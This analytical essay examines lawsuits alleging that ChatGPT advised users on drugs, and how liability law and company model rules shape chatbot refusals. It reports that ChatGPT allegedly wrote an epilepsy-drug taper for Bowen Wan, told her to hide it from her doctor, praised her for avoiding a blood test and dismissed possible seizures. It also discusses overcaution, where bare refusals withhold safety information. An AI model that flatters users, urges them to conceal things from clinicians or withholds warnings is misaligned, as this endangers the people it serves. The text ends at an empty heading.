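She took lamotrigine for epilepsy. It had reduced her seizures from almost daily to a few a month, but she felt it made her slower to speak. In November 2025, Amazon told her she would lose her job. She needed a new one by mid-February to stay in the United States, and she was afraid of failing interviews in English. In January she asked ChatGPT about reducing the lamotrigine.

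*Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (Cara, 2026) reports her parents' allegation that ChatGPT sometimes advised her to talk to her doctor but eventually wrote a 25-day schedule for stopping the drug completely. They allege that before an appointment with her primary care doctor on 29 January, it told her not to mention the "Lam reduction plan". They also allege that she declined a blood test that would have shown how little of the drug was in her body, and that ChatGPT praised this as a "very robust avoidance strategy".

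The newspaper's reading of the logs supports much of this account. *患者与ChatGPT三年27万条对话* (2026), a summary of the investigation by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how ChatGPT went over several hours from advising Wan to consult a doctor to praising her for adjusting the medicine herself. When she said she distrusted doctors, ChatGPT told her that their advice often came from avoiding risk and was not necessarily best for her. It also approved of hiding the plan from her primary care doctor.

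As her dose fell, Wan reported symptoms that resembled her earlier seizures. Once she was on the sofa with her computer, then found herself in bed with no memory of moving. ChatGPT explained brief lapses of awareness as a "low-power mode" before sleep. In early February she went silent for minutes during a phone call with her father, who had been begging her to listen to her doctors. The next day she described this to ChatGPT and asked whether it might be nothing serious. ChatGPT told her not to worry so much about her health.

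After stopping the drug, she asked whether she should restart it and taper more slowly. ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day. She sent her last message late on 11 February and probably died the following day. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

No one can be sure she would have lived if she had kept taking lamotrigine. Sudden death also happens to people who take their epilepsy medicine, and she was still having seizures on hers. But poorly controlled seizures are a major risk factor for sudden death. According to the complaint, as reported in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), the lamotrigine level in her body was about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's range. Stopping the drug very plausibly contributed to her death, though this remains an allegation in the lawsuit.

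OpenAI's spokesperson called the case an "incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it involved an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about a day after Wan died, so the model was publicly available the whole time she used it. According to 凤凰网, the spokesperson also said that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations, asking for missing background and giving clear next steps, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. ChatGPT did all three badly for Wan, so these improvements are relevant, but the statement is not evidence of how much better the newer models are.

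### Was the taper too fast?

The drug's label casts some doubt on the obvious explanation, that ChatGPT gave Wan a reckless schedule. According to EconoTimes, the American label recommends reducing lamotrigine in stages over at least two weeks, unless safety concerns require a faster withdrawal. The alleged schedule took about 25 days, so a reviewer who checked only its length against the label would have passed it.

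Even the label's minimum, which is meant for the average patient, could have been too fast for Wan, who had severe epilepsy. But the larger mistake was probably helping her stop the drug at all. Her epilepsy doctor told The New York Times that, given her history, he would not have considered taking her off a drug that was working. A slower schedule would still have taken her off it, with the same false reassurance and without her doctor's knowledge.

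A benchmark that rewards models for supplying a taper schedule, as the 60-case test does in its alprazolam case, could therefore miss what went wrong in Wan's case. The alprazolam patient needed a way to avoid stopping abruptly because no one would prescribe the drug, whereas Wan had a supply of her medicine and a doctor who thought she should take it.

### What might have helped Wan?

A refusal might have stopped her. She was undecided, and the newspaper counted at least 158 times she expressed worry about the reduction. She could also have turned to her father, who was giving her safer advice than ChatGPT by telling her to trust her doctors. But he knew that she had sometimes changed her medicines on her own. If ChatGPT had refused to write a schedule, she might have cut her tablets without one. She was also sending 1,500 messages a week, so she would have had many chances to reword the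 question.

A partial answer would have explained why stopping was dangerous and which symptoms meant seizures were returning, without giving a schedule. This might have mattered most to Wan in February, when she was reporting possible seizures and asking whether they were serious. A plain "yes, call your clinic today" would have given her a reason to stop the plan.

A good answer in January could also have taken her complaint about side effects seriously and helped her raise it with the epilepsy clinic. This approach had already worked once, when her doctor agreed to change her antidepressant. It might have failed this time, since the doctor was against stopping lamotrigine and she was running out of time to find a job. But even if she had then stopped taking it against his advice, he would have known and could have watched for seizures.

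### Four kinds of failure

The harmful replies in the two cases failed in four main ways:

| Failure | Sam Nelson | Bowen Wan |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | A sedative presented as a reasonable remedy for nausea after kratom | Possible seizures explained as "low-power mode" or withdrawal |
| Encouragement | Praise for a plan to take more cough syrup | Praise for changing her own dose, and urging to persevere |
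| Concealment from clinicians | None reported | Allegedly told not to mention the plan before an appointment |
| Drift over long conversations | An emergency warning, then casual advice within ten hours | Advice to see a doctor, then praise for acting alone within several hours |

Wrong facts do more damage when the user trusts the source. According to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026), Nelson once told his mother that ChatGPT "had to be right" because it had access to everything on the internet. Wan had more reason to doubt it, because she had lived with epilepsy for years and knew the symptoms. She raised her doubts repeatedly, but ChatGPT kept explaining the symptoms away.

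A chatbot can get every fact right and still encourage someone to use a drug. That encouragement can affect how much people take, even if they would have used the drug anyway. Nelson would probably have taken cough syrup whatever ChatGPT replied, but its praise gave him a reason to take more. A study that recorded only whether he used the drug would have missed any effect on the amount.

Some support for a person's choices is normal in harm reduction, and people soon stop seeing a counsellor who scolds them. Virdi quotes Joshua White, who founded a support line for people using psychedelics. White thinks validation can be an important part of harm reduction but is sometimes dangerous, and that a human can sense when it is. GPT-4o was known to be too agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because of this. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* points out that ChatGPT mirrored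 Nelson's tone for many hours while he was intoxicated or planning to be.

Concealment is the easiest of the four to condemn because hiding a taper from a doctor doesn't make it safer, and it removes the person most likely to notice that something is wrong. The surveys of people stopping antidepressants showed that many patients already hide their plans because they expect the doctor to say no. A chatbot can respect that decision and still explain what the patient loses by it. ChatGPT allegedly coached Wan before her doctor's appointment, making a visit that might have interrupted the taper into another obstacle to get past.

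Drift is harder to explain, and over Nelson's 18 months it probably had more than one cause. OpenAI has acknowledged, as SFGATE notes, that a model's safety training can weaken as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT can also draw on a user's earlier conversations, and Nelson's stored history was full by the time he died. He had also learned to reword his questions. The model had changed too, since GPT-4o came out in 2024 and so cannot have produced the 2023 refusal. But a change of model can't explain why, two weeks before his death, the replies went from an emergency warning to casual advice in a single conversation.

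Not all of these failures are reasons to refuse. A company could train a model never to encourage drug use or help anyone deceive a doctor, and the model could still explain which drugs are dangerous together. Refusing also doesn't reliably prevent drift, because a model that declines at first may comply after many more requests. But the failures may be hard to separate in practice. The same tendency to please users may lead a model to plan a taper against medical advice and then praise the user for following the plan.

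Most of the tests described in the previous section would have missed these problems, because they grade the reply to a single question, and ChatGPT's first reply to the Xanax emergency was excellent.

### Why deaths after refusals are hard to see

A week or more after Nelson's death, his mother opened his computer to look for his friends' contact details and saw a ChatGPT conversation. She spent more than 40 hours reading the logs. Wan's parents found her logs on her phone while settling her affairs. Both families had a long written record of the chatbot's advice, often with times attached, that they could take to lawyers and reporters.

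Suppose instead that Nelson had taken too much kratom on the night of the first refusal. In the chat log, his mother would have found a question, a two-sentence refusal and his reply, "Hopefully I don't overdose then". She might have thought the chatbot had done the right thing. The log would not have included anything he read next, perhaps on a forum. Nor would it have shown which warning he needed or whether he would have followed it. Such a log would be a weak basis for a news story and a weaker one for a lawsuit.

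| Reply | The person comes to harm | The person stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The log contains the advice, and relatives may find it | The person has little reason to report anything |
| Refusal | The log contains a short refusal that looks responsible | The person has little reason to report anything |

Only the case in the top left regularly becomes public. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1370* records Nelson's death from SFGATE's reporting. An entry like that requires a death, a chat log and someone willing to publish the log. The database is useful for learning how answers go wrong, but it can't include someone who died after being refused if nobody connected the two, or someone who read a warning and poured the drug away.

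Successful refusals also go unrecorded. If a curious teenager asks about GHB, is refused and loses interest, no one hears about it. Some deaths after harmful answers must go unnoticed too, because relatives can't unlock the phone or never think to look. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how often answers or refusals kill people.

If chatbots' answers about drugs caused five deaths in a year and prevented fifty, the public would hear about the five at most. It would hear the same if the answers had prevented none. A company that judged its answers only by lawsuits and news reports would have the same reason to stop giving them in both cases, even though in the first case they saved 45 lives overall.

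## Does liability law push companies towards refusal?

If Sam Nelson had died on the night of the 2023 refusal, his mother would probably have had no case against OpenAI, even if she could prove that one warning would have saved him. American tort law, the rules on when people can sue for harm, usually distinguishes between hurting someone and failing to help them. A man may have to pay damages if he assures a stranger that the ice on a lake is safe to walk on and it breaks, but he usually owes nothing if he sees the stranger heading for thin ice and keeps quiet.

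This rule makes refusing look safer than answering for a chatbot company. The company can be sued if its chatbot gives a wrong dose. A reply that only declines leaves users roughly where they were before they asked, and a court would probably find that the company had no duty to do more. That is a prediction, since nobody seems to have sued an AI company over a refusal.

### When a stranger starts to help

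People who choose to help are an exception. Section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that courts often follow, covers anyone who takes on a service that another person needs for protection. Careless helpers are liable if they increase the risk of harm, or if the other person relied on them and was hurt as a result. In *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), a woman fell ill in a New York department store. The staff had no duty to treat her, but they moved her to the store's infirmary, where she died six hours later. Moving her had hidden her from anyone who might have called an ambulance.

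*Defensive AI* (Gringras, 2026) applies this reasoning to chatbots. Gringras, a physician, also created *IatroBench* (2026), the 60-case test described earlier. The article imagines a woman with headaches, trouble with her side vision and unexplained weight loss, which together suggest a tumour of the pituitary gland. A chatbot tells her that headaches are common and that screens strain the eyes, so she stops worrying. Without a reply, she might have booked an appointment, so the vague answer has left her worse off than silence. A company that tries to prevent lawsuits by training its model to avoid alarming people may therefore expose itself to a different kind of lawsuit. Gringras calls this "defensive AI".

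The exception also makes it easier to prove causation. Someone who sues over missing information normally has to show that they would have acted differently with it. Some courts applying section 323 ask only whether the careless help increased the risk. The chat log would show what the user was told, and a lawyer could ask the model the same question in a doctor's words to show what it had left out. This test works only while the company still runs the model, and OpenAI has already retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

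In the tests, the withholding varied between models and between one model's replies to the same question, although Gringras describes it as "deterministic and systematic".

A bigger problem is that the theory penalises false reassurance, which a plain refusal doesn't give. A chatbot that replies only that it can't discuss GHB has hardly begun to help. Companies could therefore escape both kinds of liability by refusing whole categories of questions, although Gringras concludes that they can do so only by giving complete information with suitable context. Refusing is also cheaper. If courts adopted the theory, some companies might replace vague answers with full ones, and others with refusals.

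Gringras's best reply is that companies have encouraged people to rely on them. In *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), New York's police had posted a crossing guard so regularly that parents let their children walk to school alone. One day the guard was absent and a car hit a child, and the court held the city liable. But those parents didn't know the guard was missing, whereas someone who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere.

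### The claims against OpenAI

The families of Nelson and Wan are suing over answers, and so is Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida who survived. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in July, alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It allegedly told him to stay in his recliner and to treat his condition as serious only after eight to ten more episodes. On 13 July 2025 he asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT called it "not something dangerous". Hours later, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused them.

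This is close to the false reassurance that worries Gringras, but Winters's lawyers plead the exception for helpers against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for taking personal charge of GPT-4o's safety testing and allegedly cutting it short. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a month earlier, also includes a claim of negligent undertaking.

The main claims in these suits differ in how they would affect a company that answers carefully:

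| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | Risk to a careful, accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was unreasonably dangerous, often because a safer design was feasible | Low |
| Failure to warn | The company did not warn adequately of dangers it knew about or could have known about | Low, if the warnings are clear |
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care | Low |
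| Unlicensed practice of medicine | The company did something that only a licensed clinician may do | Possibly high, however good the answer |

Plaintiffs bringing design claims can use a company's past caution as evidence against it. PPC Land reports that Nelson's parents accuse OpenAI of removing safety measures, and ChatGPT's refusal in 2023 would help them argue that a more cautious design was possible. The Winters complaint similarly alleges that OpenAI could already make ChatGPT end conversations about copyrighted works but chose not to do so for medical conversations. Gringras makes the reverse argument that if a model gives doctors a full answer, the company can't easily claim it was impossible to build one that gives patients a fuller answer.

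Courts have not yet decided any of the three suits. The most important ruling so far comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after becoming dependent on a chatbot. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let his mother's product liability claims proceed. She treated the app as a product, but only for defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She also wrote that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. This was one trial judge's early decision, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will hear the case and no appeal court will review the ruling.

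It isn't clear which side of Conway's line drug advice would fall on. A lawyer could argue that a system that recommends doses is badly designed, or that the dose itself is an idea. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom encyclopaedia as a product after readers relied on it and were poisoned. Gringras thinks that case differs from AI cases because the publisher neither wrote nor edited the book, while an AI company shapes everything its model writes. Other courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, and a chatbot's instructions for a dose someone is about to take arguably resemble a chart more than an encyclopaedia.

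AI companies probably can't rely on Section 230 either. This federal law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Two of the people who wrote it have said it doesn't cover text written by AI, as Gringras notes, and Character.AI didn't raise it in *Garcia*. If a forum member posts a dangerous dose, the forum's owner is usually immune, but if ChatGPT writes the same dose, OpenAI probably isn't. A refusal can therefore send someone to a source that has less legal reason to be careful.

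### Could a good answer be illegal?

The licensing claim would push companies hardest towards refusal. Wan's parents argue that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence when it designed her taper, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Nelson's parents make the same argument about his doses, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. If a court agreed, a slow, well-planned taper for the alprazolam patient might be as unlawful as a dangerous one. A regulator could still object even if the patient did well and had nothing to sue over.

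The Winters complaint relies on two California statutes. No court seems to have decided whether a company can break the older one, the licensing statute, through a chatbot. The newer one, section 4999.9 of the state's Business and Professions Code, bans AI systems from using terms that imply their advice comes from a licensed human. Under California's rules of evidence, breaking a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence, which OpenAI would then have to rebut.

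However, section 4999.9 took effect on 1 January 2026, months after Nelson died and Winters fell ill. It was in force when ChatGPT allegedly wrote Wan's schedule. It also covers only wording that implies a licence, not medical advice in general. In the complaint's examples, ChatGPT sounds confident and knowledgeable but doesn't present itself as a human doctor. The law better fits Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI, which, according to ABC15, claims that the company's bots posed as real doctors.

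The licensing theory is spreading beyond medicine. *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, in the ABA Journal, reports that an insurance company blames ChatGPT for encouraging a woman to file dozens of pointless court motions.

The remedies the plaintiffs seek matter as much as their legal theories. Winters asks for "hard-coded refusals for medical treatment and diagnoses inquiries" and for ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when someone needs immediate medical help. The refusals might have protected him from months of bad advice, but they would also apply to a person asking whether it is safe to stop Xanax overnight. Ending the conversation could be even worse if ChatGPT had not yet told someone whose friend had collapsed to call an ambulance.

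Other plaintiffs also want ChatGPT to answer less. Nelson's parents want OpenAI to pause its healthcare products. In a case about a stalker's delusions, the plaintiff wants OpenAI to stop providing therapy through ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suicide case in which the parents fault OpenAI for designing ChatGPT to stay engaged with suicidal users "rather than refuse or disengage". A lawyer advising an AI company would see all of these cases as reasons to refuse more.

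### New statutes, and a contrast with England

Legislators have concentrated on mental health and on chatbots that pose as professionals. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users, including referrals to crisis services, and lets people sue over violations. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000.

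Etkin and Joralemon, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, note that neither SB 243 nor AB 489, the bill that created section 4999.9, addresses harm reduction. Neither law gives a company credit for warning someone about GHB and alcohol. SB 243 does show that a legislature can require a chatbot to supply certain safety information, so a similar requirement for overdoses would not be a large legal change.

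England and Wales have a similar rule about strangers who do nothing, but product liability is less of a threat there. Marks & Clerk's *Doctors bots and the buck* explains that courts have held that software isn't a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so an injured user would generally have to prove negligence instead. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, plans to review the law, while the European Union is extending its product liability rules to cover AI. If fear of product liability were the main cause of refusals, a company might answer more freely in England than in the United States. But companies usually run the same models in both countries, so British users may get replies shaped by American law.

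### What pharmacists owe their customers

Pharmacists provide the best legal argument against refusing everything. Courts once treated them as little more than people who filled orders from doctors, but some have since required them to use what they know:

| Case | What the pharmacy did | What the court required |
|---|---|---|
| *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (Pennsylvania, 1986) | Dispensed a migraine drug whose instructions gave no maximum dose | Check unclear instructions with the doctor or the patient |
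| *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (Indiana, 1994) | Kept refilling a dangerous drug faster than prescribed | Stop refilling when the pattern is unreasonable |
| *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (Illinois, 2002) | Sold a painkiller despite an allergy in the customer's record | Warn the customer or the doctor |
| *Cottam v. CVS* (Massachusetts, 2002) | Gave a list of side effects that omitted a serious one | Make a warning complete if it appears complete |

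In *Riff*, the jury put 65% of the blame on the pharmacy. The court in *Happel* stressed how little effort a warning would have taken, since the pharmacist only had to telephone the doctor or tell the customer. A chatbot can warn a user even more easily.

Three of the four cases have parallels in Nelson's story. He had told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom, so it had enough information to warn him, as the pharmacy in *Happel* did. His logs showed 18 months of escalating drug use, similar to the early refills in *Hooks*. The reply on his last night warned him about the combination but then suggested a dose, which could have made the danger seem manageable. An incomplete warning like this might create more liability than silence.

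But a pharmacist who says nothing about an allergy has supplied the dangerous medicine, while a chatbot that refuses to discuss GHB leaves the user with only the GHB they already had. Pharmacists also have a licence, a prescription to check and a doctor to call. And *Hooks* is about a duty to refuse, so it supports stopping a conversation about higher and higher doses at least as well as it supports continuing it.

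*Cottam* is the most useful of the four for deciding what a chatbot should write. CVS was liable because its list of side effects looked complete, and a single warning label would not have created a duty to mention every side effect. This suggests that a partial answer is legally safer if it makes clear what it leaves out. A chatbot could list the emergency signs of benzodiazepine withdrawal and add that it has not provided a taper schedule. CVS could also have avoided liability by handing out no list, so even this case leaves companies the option of refusing.

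### Discussing drugs and supplying them

A company might also refuse because it fears prosecution for helping people use illegal drugs. *Conant v. Walters* (2002) makes that fear look exaggerated. The federal government had threatened to revoke doctors' authority to prescribe controlled drugs if they recommended marijuana. A federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protected doctors who discussed or recommended the drug, but not those who prescribed it or helped a patient obtain it. By analogy, a chatbot can explain which drugs make GHB deadlier but shouldn't help anyone find a dealer.

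The legal position of dosing advice is less clear. Etkin and Joralemon accept warnings about interactions, but they suggest that the same advice on dosing psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, might assist legal therapy in Portland but a federal crime in Boise. That may overstate the danger, since *Conant* protected a recommendation to use an illegal drug. Still, a cautious company would notice that even two advocates of answering have doubts about giving doses.

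*Conant* also won't protect a company from a lawsuit by Nelson's parents, because it limited what the government could do to doctors for speaking. Patients have always been able to sue doctors whose advice injures them. A chatbot company might not even get the doctors' protection from the government, because Conway declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

### Is this like defensive medicine?

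Doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes order unnecessary tests or avoid risky patients, a habit known as defensive medicine. In 2003, Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties that attract many lawsuits, such as obstetrics and neurosurgery. Of these, 93% reported practising defensive medicine. That figure may be inflated, because Pennsylvania was having a malpractice insurance crisis and the doctors had an interest in showing that lawsuits were harming care.

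Self-reports also don't show how much care changed. *IatroBench* cites an estimate that defensive medicine cost the United States $45.6 billion in 2008, but the researchers who produced it rated the evidence as low quality. Frakes and Gruber (2019) tested the effect better by studying active-duty soldiers, who could not sue over treatment in military hospitals. This immunity was associated with about 5% less spending on hospital care, and the soldiers had no measurably worse outcomes. So nearly all doctors may feel the pressure even though it changes their work only modestly.

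Another problem with the comparison is that defensive medicine usually means doing too much. A doctor already has a duty to the patient and can be sued for missing a cancer, so ordering an extra scan is protection. An AI company has no such clear duty, so it protects itself by helping less. It more closely resembles the doctors in the Pennsylvania survey who avoided complicated patients. A chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department also resembles a doctor who orders needless scans, because in both cases someone else bears most of the cost.

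Fear of liability may also affect whether clinicians use AI at all. In *Defensive medicine in the era of artificial intelligence*, Natale predicts that Italian doctors will respond by ordering extra tests, keeping excessive records and sometimes refusing to use AI.

### What evidence is there that liability causes refusals?

There is very little evidence that liability law pushes companies towards refusal. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) warned that greater liability can lead to aggressive moderation with undesirable side effects. The warning is plausible but rests on an analogy with content moderation. *IatroBench* describes the downsides of defensive AI as "unmeasured", and its test of what models withhold can't show why they withhold it.

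Companies have also become more willing to answer even as their legal risks have grown. Etkin and Joralemon report that the share of AI responses with a medical disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. A disclaimer is easy to add and may help in court, so a company concerned mainly with legal risk would probably have kept it. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies demanding safety reforms, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health a month later.

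On health questions in general, then, competition for users seems to have outweighed the fear of lawsuits. Liability could still matter for a few sensitive topics, such as doses of illegal drugs, where a company gains few customers by answering and risks very bad press. But a company would also refuse those questions if it were worried about its reputation or sincerely believed a wrong dose might kill someone.

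The content of refusals is weak evidence of whether liability drives them. A company concerned mainly about users would have its model list the signs of an overdose even when it withheld dosage information. A bare refusal like the one the San Francisco counsellor received is harder to explain as concern for users, although clumsy training could produce it even if no lawyer was involved.

Internal documents would be much better evidence, and the current lawsuits may force OpenAI to disclose some. Researchers could also check whether models refuse more after an important ruling. Until then, it is reasonable to suspect that liability drives companies towards refusal, but the main evidence is that the law gives them an incentive to refuse.

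### Safe harbour or standard of care?

Two kinds of reform could weaken the legal incentive to refuse. A safe harbour would protect a company from lawsuits over certain answers if it met set conditions. A defined standard of care would set out what a reasonable chatbot does, so courts could find a company at fault for an unreasonable refusal as well as for a bad answer.

| Approach | Effect on answers | Effect on refusals | Main weakness |
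|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to current tort law | Companies may pay for harmful ones | Usually safe for the company | Omission harm goes uncompensated |
| Hard-coded refusals, as Winters requests | Few medical answers remain | Required | Ignores people who will act anyway |
| Safe harbour | Protected if they meet the conditions | Still allowed | May protect a harmful answer that meets the conditions |
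| Standard of care | Judged against good practice | Could count as a failure | Courts or regulators have to define good practice |

A safe harbour would have precedents. Etkin and Joralemon note that the law gives immunity to needle exchange workers and poison control centres, but not to chatbots. They prefer a standard of care based on what doctors do. Doctors can't prescribe most illegal drugs, but the American Society of Addiction Medicine recommends that they counsel patients on safer use. Under this standard, a chatbot would answer questions about drug interactions and fentanyl test strips, and refer people to addiction specialists and harm-reduction services.

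A standard of care could penalise a bare refusal. But someone would still have to sue, and relatives rarely learn that a refusal contributed to a death. Anyone who did sue would have to prove that the person who died would have followed a warning. In practice, companies would therefore still face more claims over answers than over refusals.

A safe harbour is simpler, but its conditions would need careful drafting. If it protected any taper that met the minimum period on the drug's label, it would have protected the schedule ChatGPT allegedly wrote for Wan. A narrower version could cover warnings about dangerous combinations, overdose signs and sudden withdrawal, and leave personal doses and schedules under ordinary tort law. It would not compel companies to answer, but they could no longer cite the risk of being sued as a reason to withhold those warnings.

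## What do company rules and training tell models to do?

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives a little evidence on whether fear of lawsuits shapes refusals. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) lists three aims: making models useful, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm". Legal risk is therefore one reason for the rules, but none of the rules on drugs or medicines mentions it.

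### What OpenAI's rules cover

On medical, legal and financial questions, OpenAI wants the model to inform people without giving definitive advice that a licensed professional should give. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. A good reply explains the usual cause, suggests getting up slowly and describes when to see a doctor, while a bad one just gives a diagnosis. Another example, about buying shares, shows that declining and offering generalities also breaks the rule. For the patient running out of alprazolam, the rule seems to call for a partial answer that explains the danger of stopping suddenly and the warning signs, but gives no personal schedule.

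The rule on illicit behaviour is stricter. If a user reveals an illicit plan, the model should refuse to help, even with information it would have given in another context, because helping would imply endorsement. The Spec gives the example of calculating the volume of a spherical bomb. The model should do this for someone who simply asks, but not for someone who wants to buy enough explosives to build one.

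A rule against helping people who reveal a plan works for bombs, which mainly threaten other people, but it could backfire with drugs. Read strictly, the rule lets the model answer someone who asks how GHB interacts with alcohol, but makes it less helpful to someone who says they are taking GHB tonight and want to make it safer, who is the person most likely to act. It also gives people a reason to hide facts that the model needs to give a useful warning.

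This rule can also be read less strictly. Its examples concern bombs and a shooting, so taking a drug may not count as illicit behaviour at all. Even when the model refuses, it may describe possible consequences and suggest resources, so it could still warn about alcohol.

Another rule bars detailed steps for activities that are illicit or could hurt people. Its drug example is making methamphetamine, which the model may discuss in general terms without giving a recipe. If information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should stick to neutral facts and leave out instructions and calculations. This would probably allow a list of drugs that make GHB deadlier, but not a dose calculation.

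The Spec also tells the model to try to prevent imminent harm and to avoid advice that could cause immediate injury if it were wrong. How much advice the model should give depends on the risk and the skill needed to manage it. OpenAI approves of recommending professional guidance to a first-time chainsaw user, but it counts the same recommendation to someone chopping vegetables with a loose grip as a violation, commenting "Refuses to be helpful". By this reasoning, a warning not to mix two drugs is easy to justify because following it takes no skill, while a schedule for tapering off a drug is harder to justify because someone has to notice when the taper is going wrong.

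Under the Spec, if two of the highest-level rules conflict, the model "should default to inaction". That is a sensible precaution for an AI that can delete files, but it treats inaction as harmless. A person about to mix two drugs could get no warning as a result. Other parts of the Spec favour answering. They commit ChatGPT to giving people easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information" and treat wrong medication doses as errors to reduce by being accurate and open about uncertainty.

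### Who can change these rules?

The Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. Developers (businesses that build products on the models) can override developer-level rules, and both developers and users can override user-level ones.

| Rule in the October 2025 Model Spec | Level | Can a developer override it? | Can a user override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
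| No detailed steps for illicit or harmful activities | Root | No | No |
| No help with illicit behaviour | Root | No | No |
| Try to prevent imminent harm | Root | No | No |
| Inform without giving regulated advice, including medical advice | Developer | Yes | No |
| Be supportive about mental health, without recommending medication | User | Yes | Yes |

A hospital could therefore let the model recommend tapers to its doctors. A harm-reduction charity could switch off the medical rule in its app, but it couldn't switch off the root rules, which are more likely to block questions about illegal drugs.

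Under the February and October 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, Bowen Wan, the engineer who died after coming off her epilepsy medicine, could not have waived the medical rule by asking. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February version, lists the rule at developer level, and it was still at that level in October. OpenAI revised the Spec again in December, a month before Wan asked about lamotrigine, so neither version is exactly the one that applied. The closest thing to an opt-out is in the mental-health rule, which users can override and which tells the model not to recommend specific medication.

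The mental-health rule also tells the model never to quit the conversation. Scott Winters's lawsuit asks for the opposite in medical emergencies.

### The October 2026 revision

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including minimising harm and faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. If a refusal counts as an action, those consequences would include harm caused by withholding information.

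In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old one and finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. A new passage tells the model to point out consequences that a user may have overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. That would suit someone who has made up their mind to stop an antidepressant, but the passage's example is an angry email, and the firm safety boundaries still apply. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

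OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says models should follow the order of authority "even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case". If a model concluded that a particular person would be safer knowing a dose, OpenAI would still expect the model to withhold it if a root rule required that.

### Terms of use

OpenAI's usage policies, which are separate from the Model Spec, apply to customers. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that the policies prohibit using OpenAI's services for "tailored advice that requires a license", including medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Under a literal reading of these terms, a person who asks ChatGPT for a personal taper schedule with no doctor involved breaks them.

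OpenAI updated these policies on 29 October 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. Rumours then spread that ChatGPT would stop giving medical advice. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reports that Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, replied that the wording wasn't new and that "Model behavior remains unchanged". A lawyer told Bloomberg Government that the aim was to shift responsibility to users. The policy may help OpenAI in court, but it is a poor guide to what ChatGPT will answer.

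### Anthropic and Google

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution's short list of absolute prohibitions covers things like biological weapons, and none concerns medicines or personal drug use. For most other requests, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh benefits against drawbacks, and it treats an unhelpful reply as a real drawback.

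Claude's constitution says Claude should generally err on the side of a person's autonomy when they want help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves. This applies to stopping an antidepressant. If someone is taking GHB illegally, Claude has to weigh the harms and benefits of helping, as it would with other requests.

The constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the reply that works best across all of them. This is the right way to think about the three kinds of user in the earlier table, but it requires guessing how many of them will act even if the model refuses, because the constitution can't give that number.

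Businesses that build on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but they can't stop it from telling users what it won't help with, so that users can look elsewhere, or from giving basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. Users can also change some defaults. For example, they can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, if nothing suggests they are in danger. Claude may also be more willing to discuss maximum medication doses with someone who is probably a doctor. So at least some of the gap between Claude's answers to doctors and to patients in the 60-case test is intended.

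Under Anthropic's usage policy, businesses whose products give people medical guidance should also have a qualified professional review the output. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app list instructions for buying illegal drugs as an example of what Gemini should not produce. The example does not cover advice on using drugs more safely.

### How training can favour refusal

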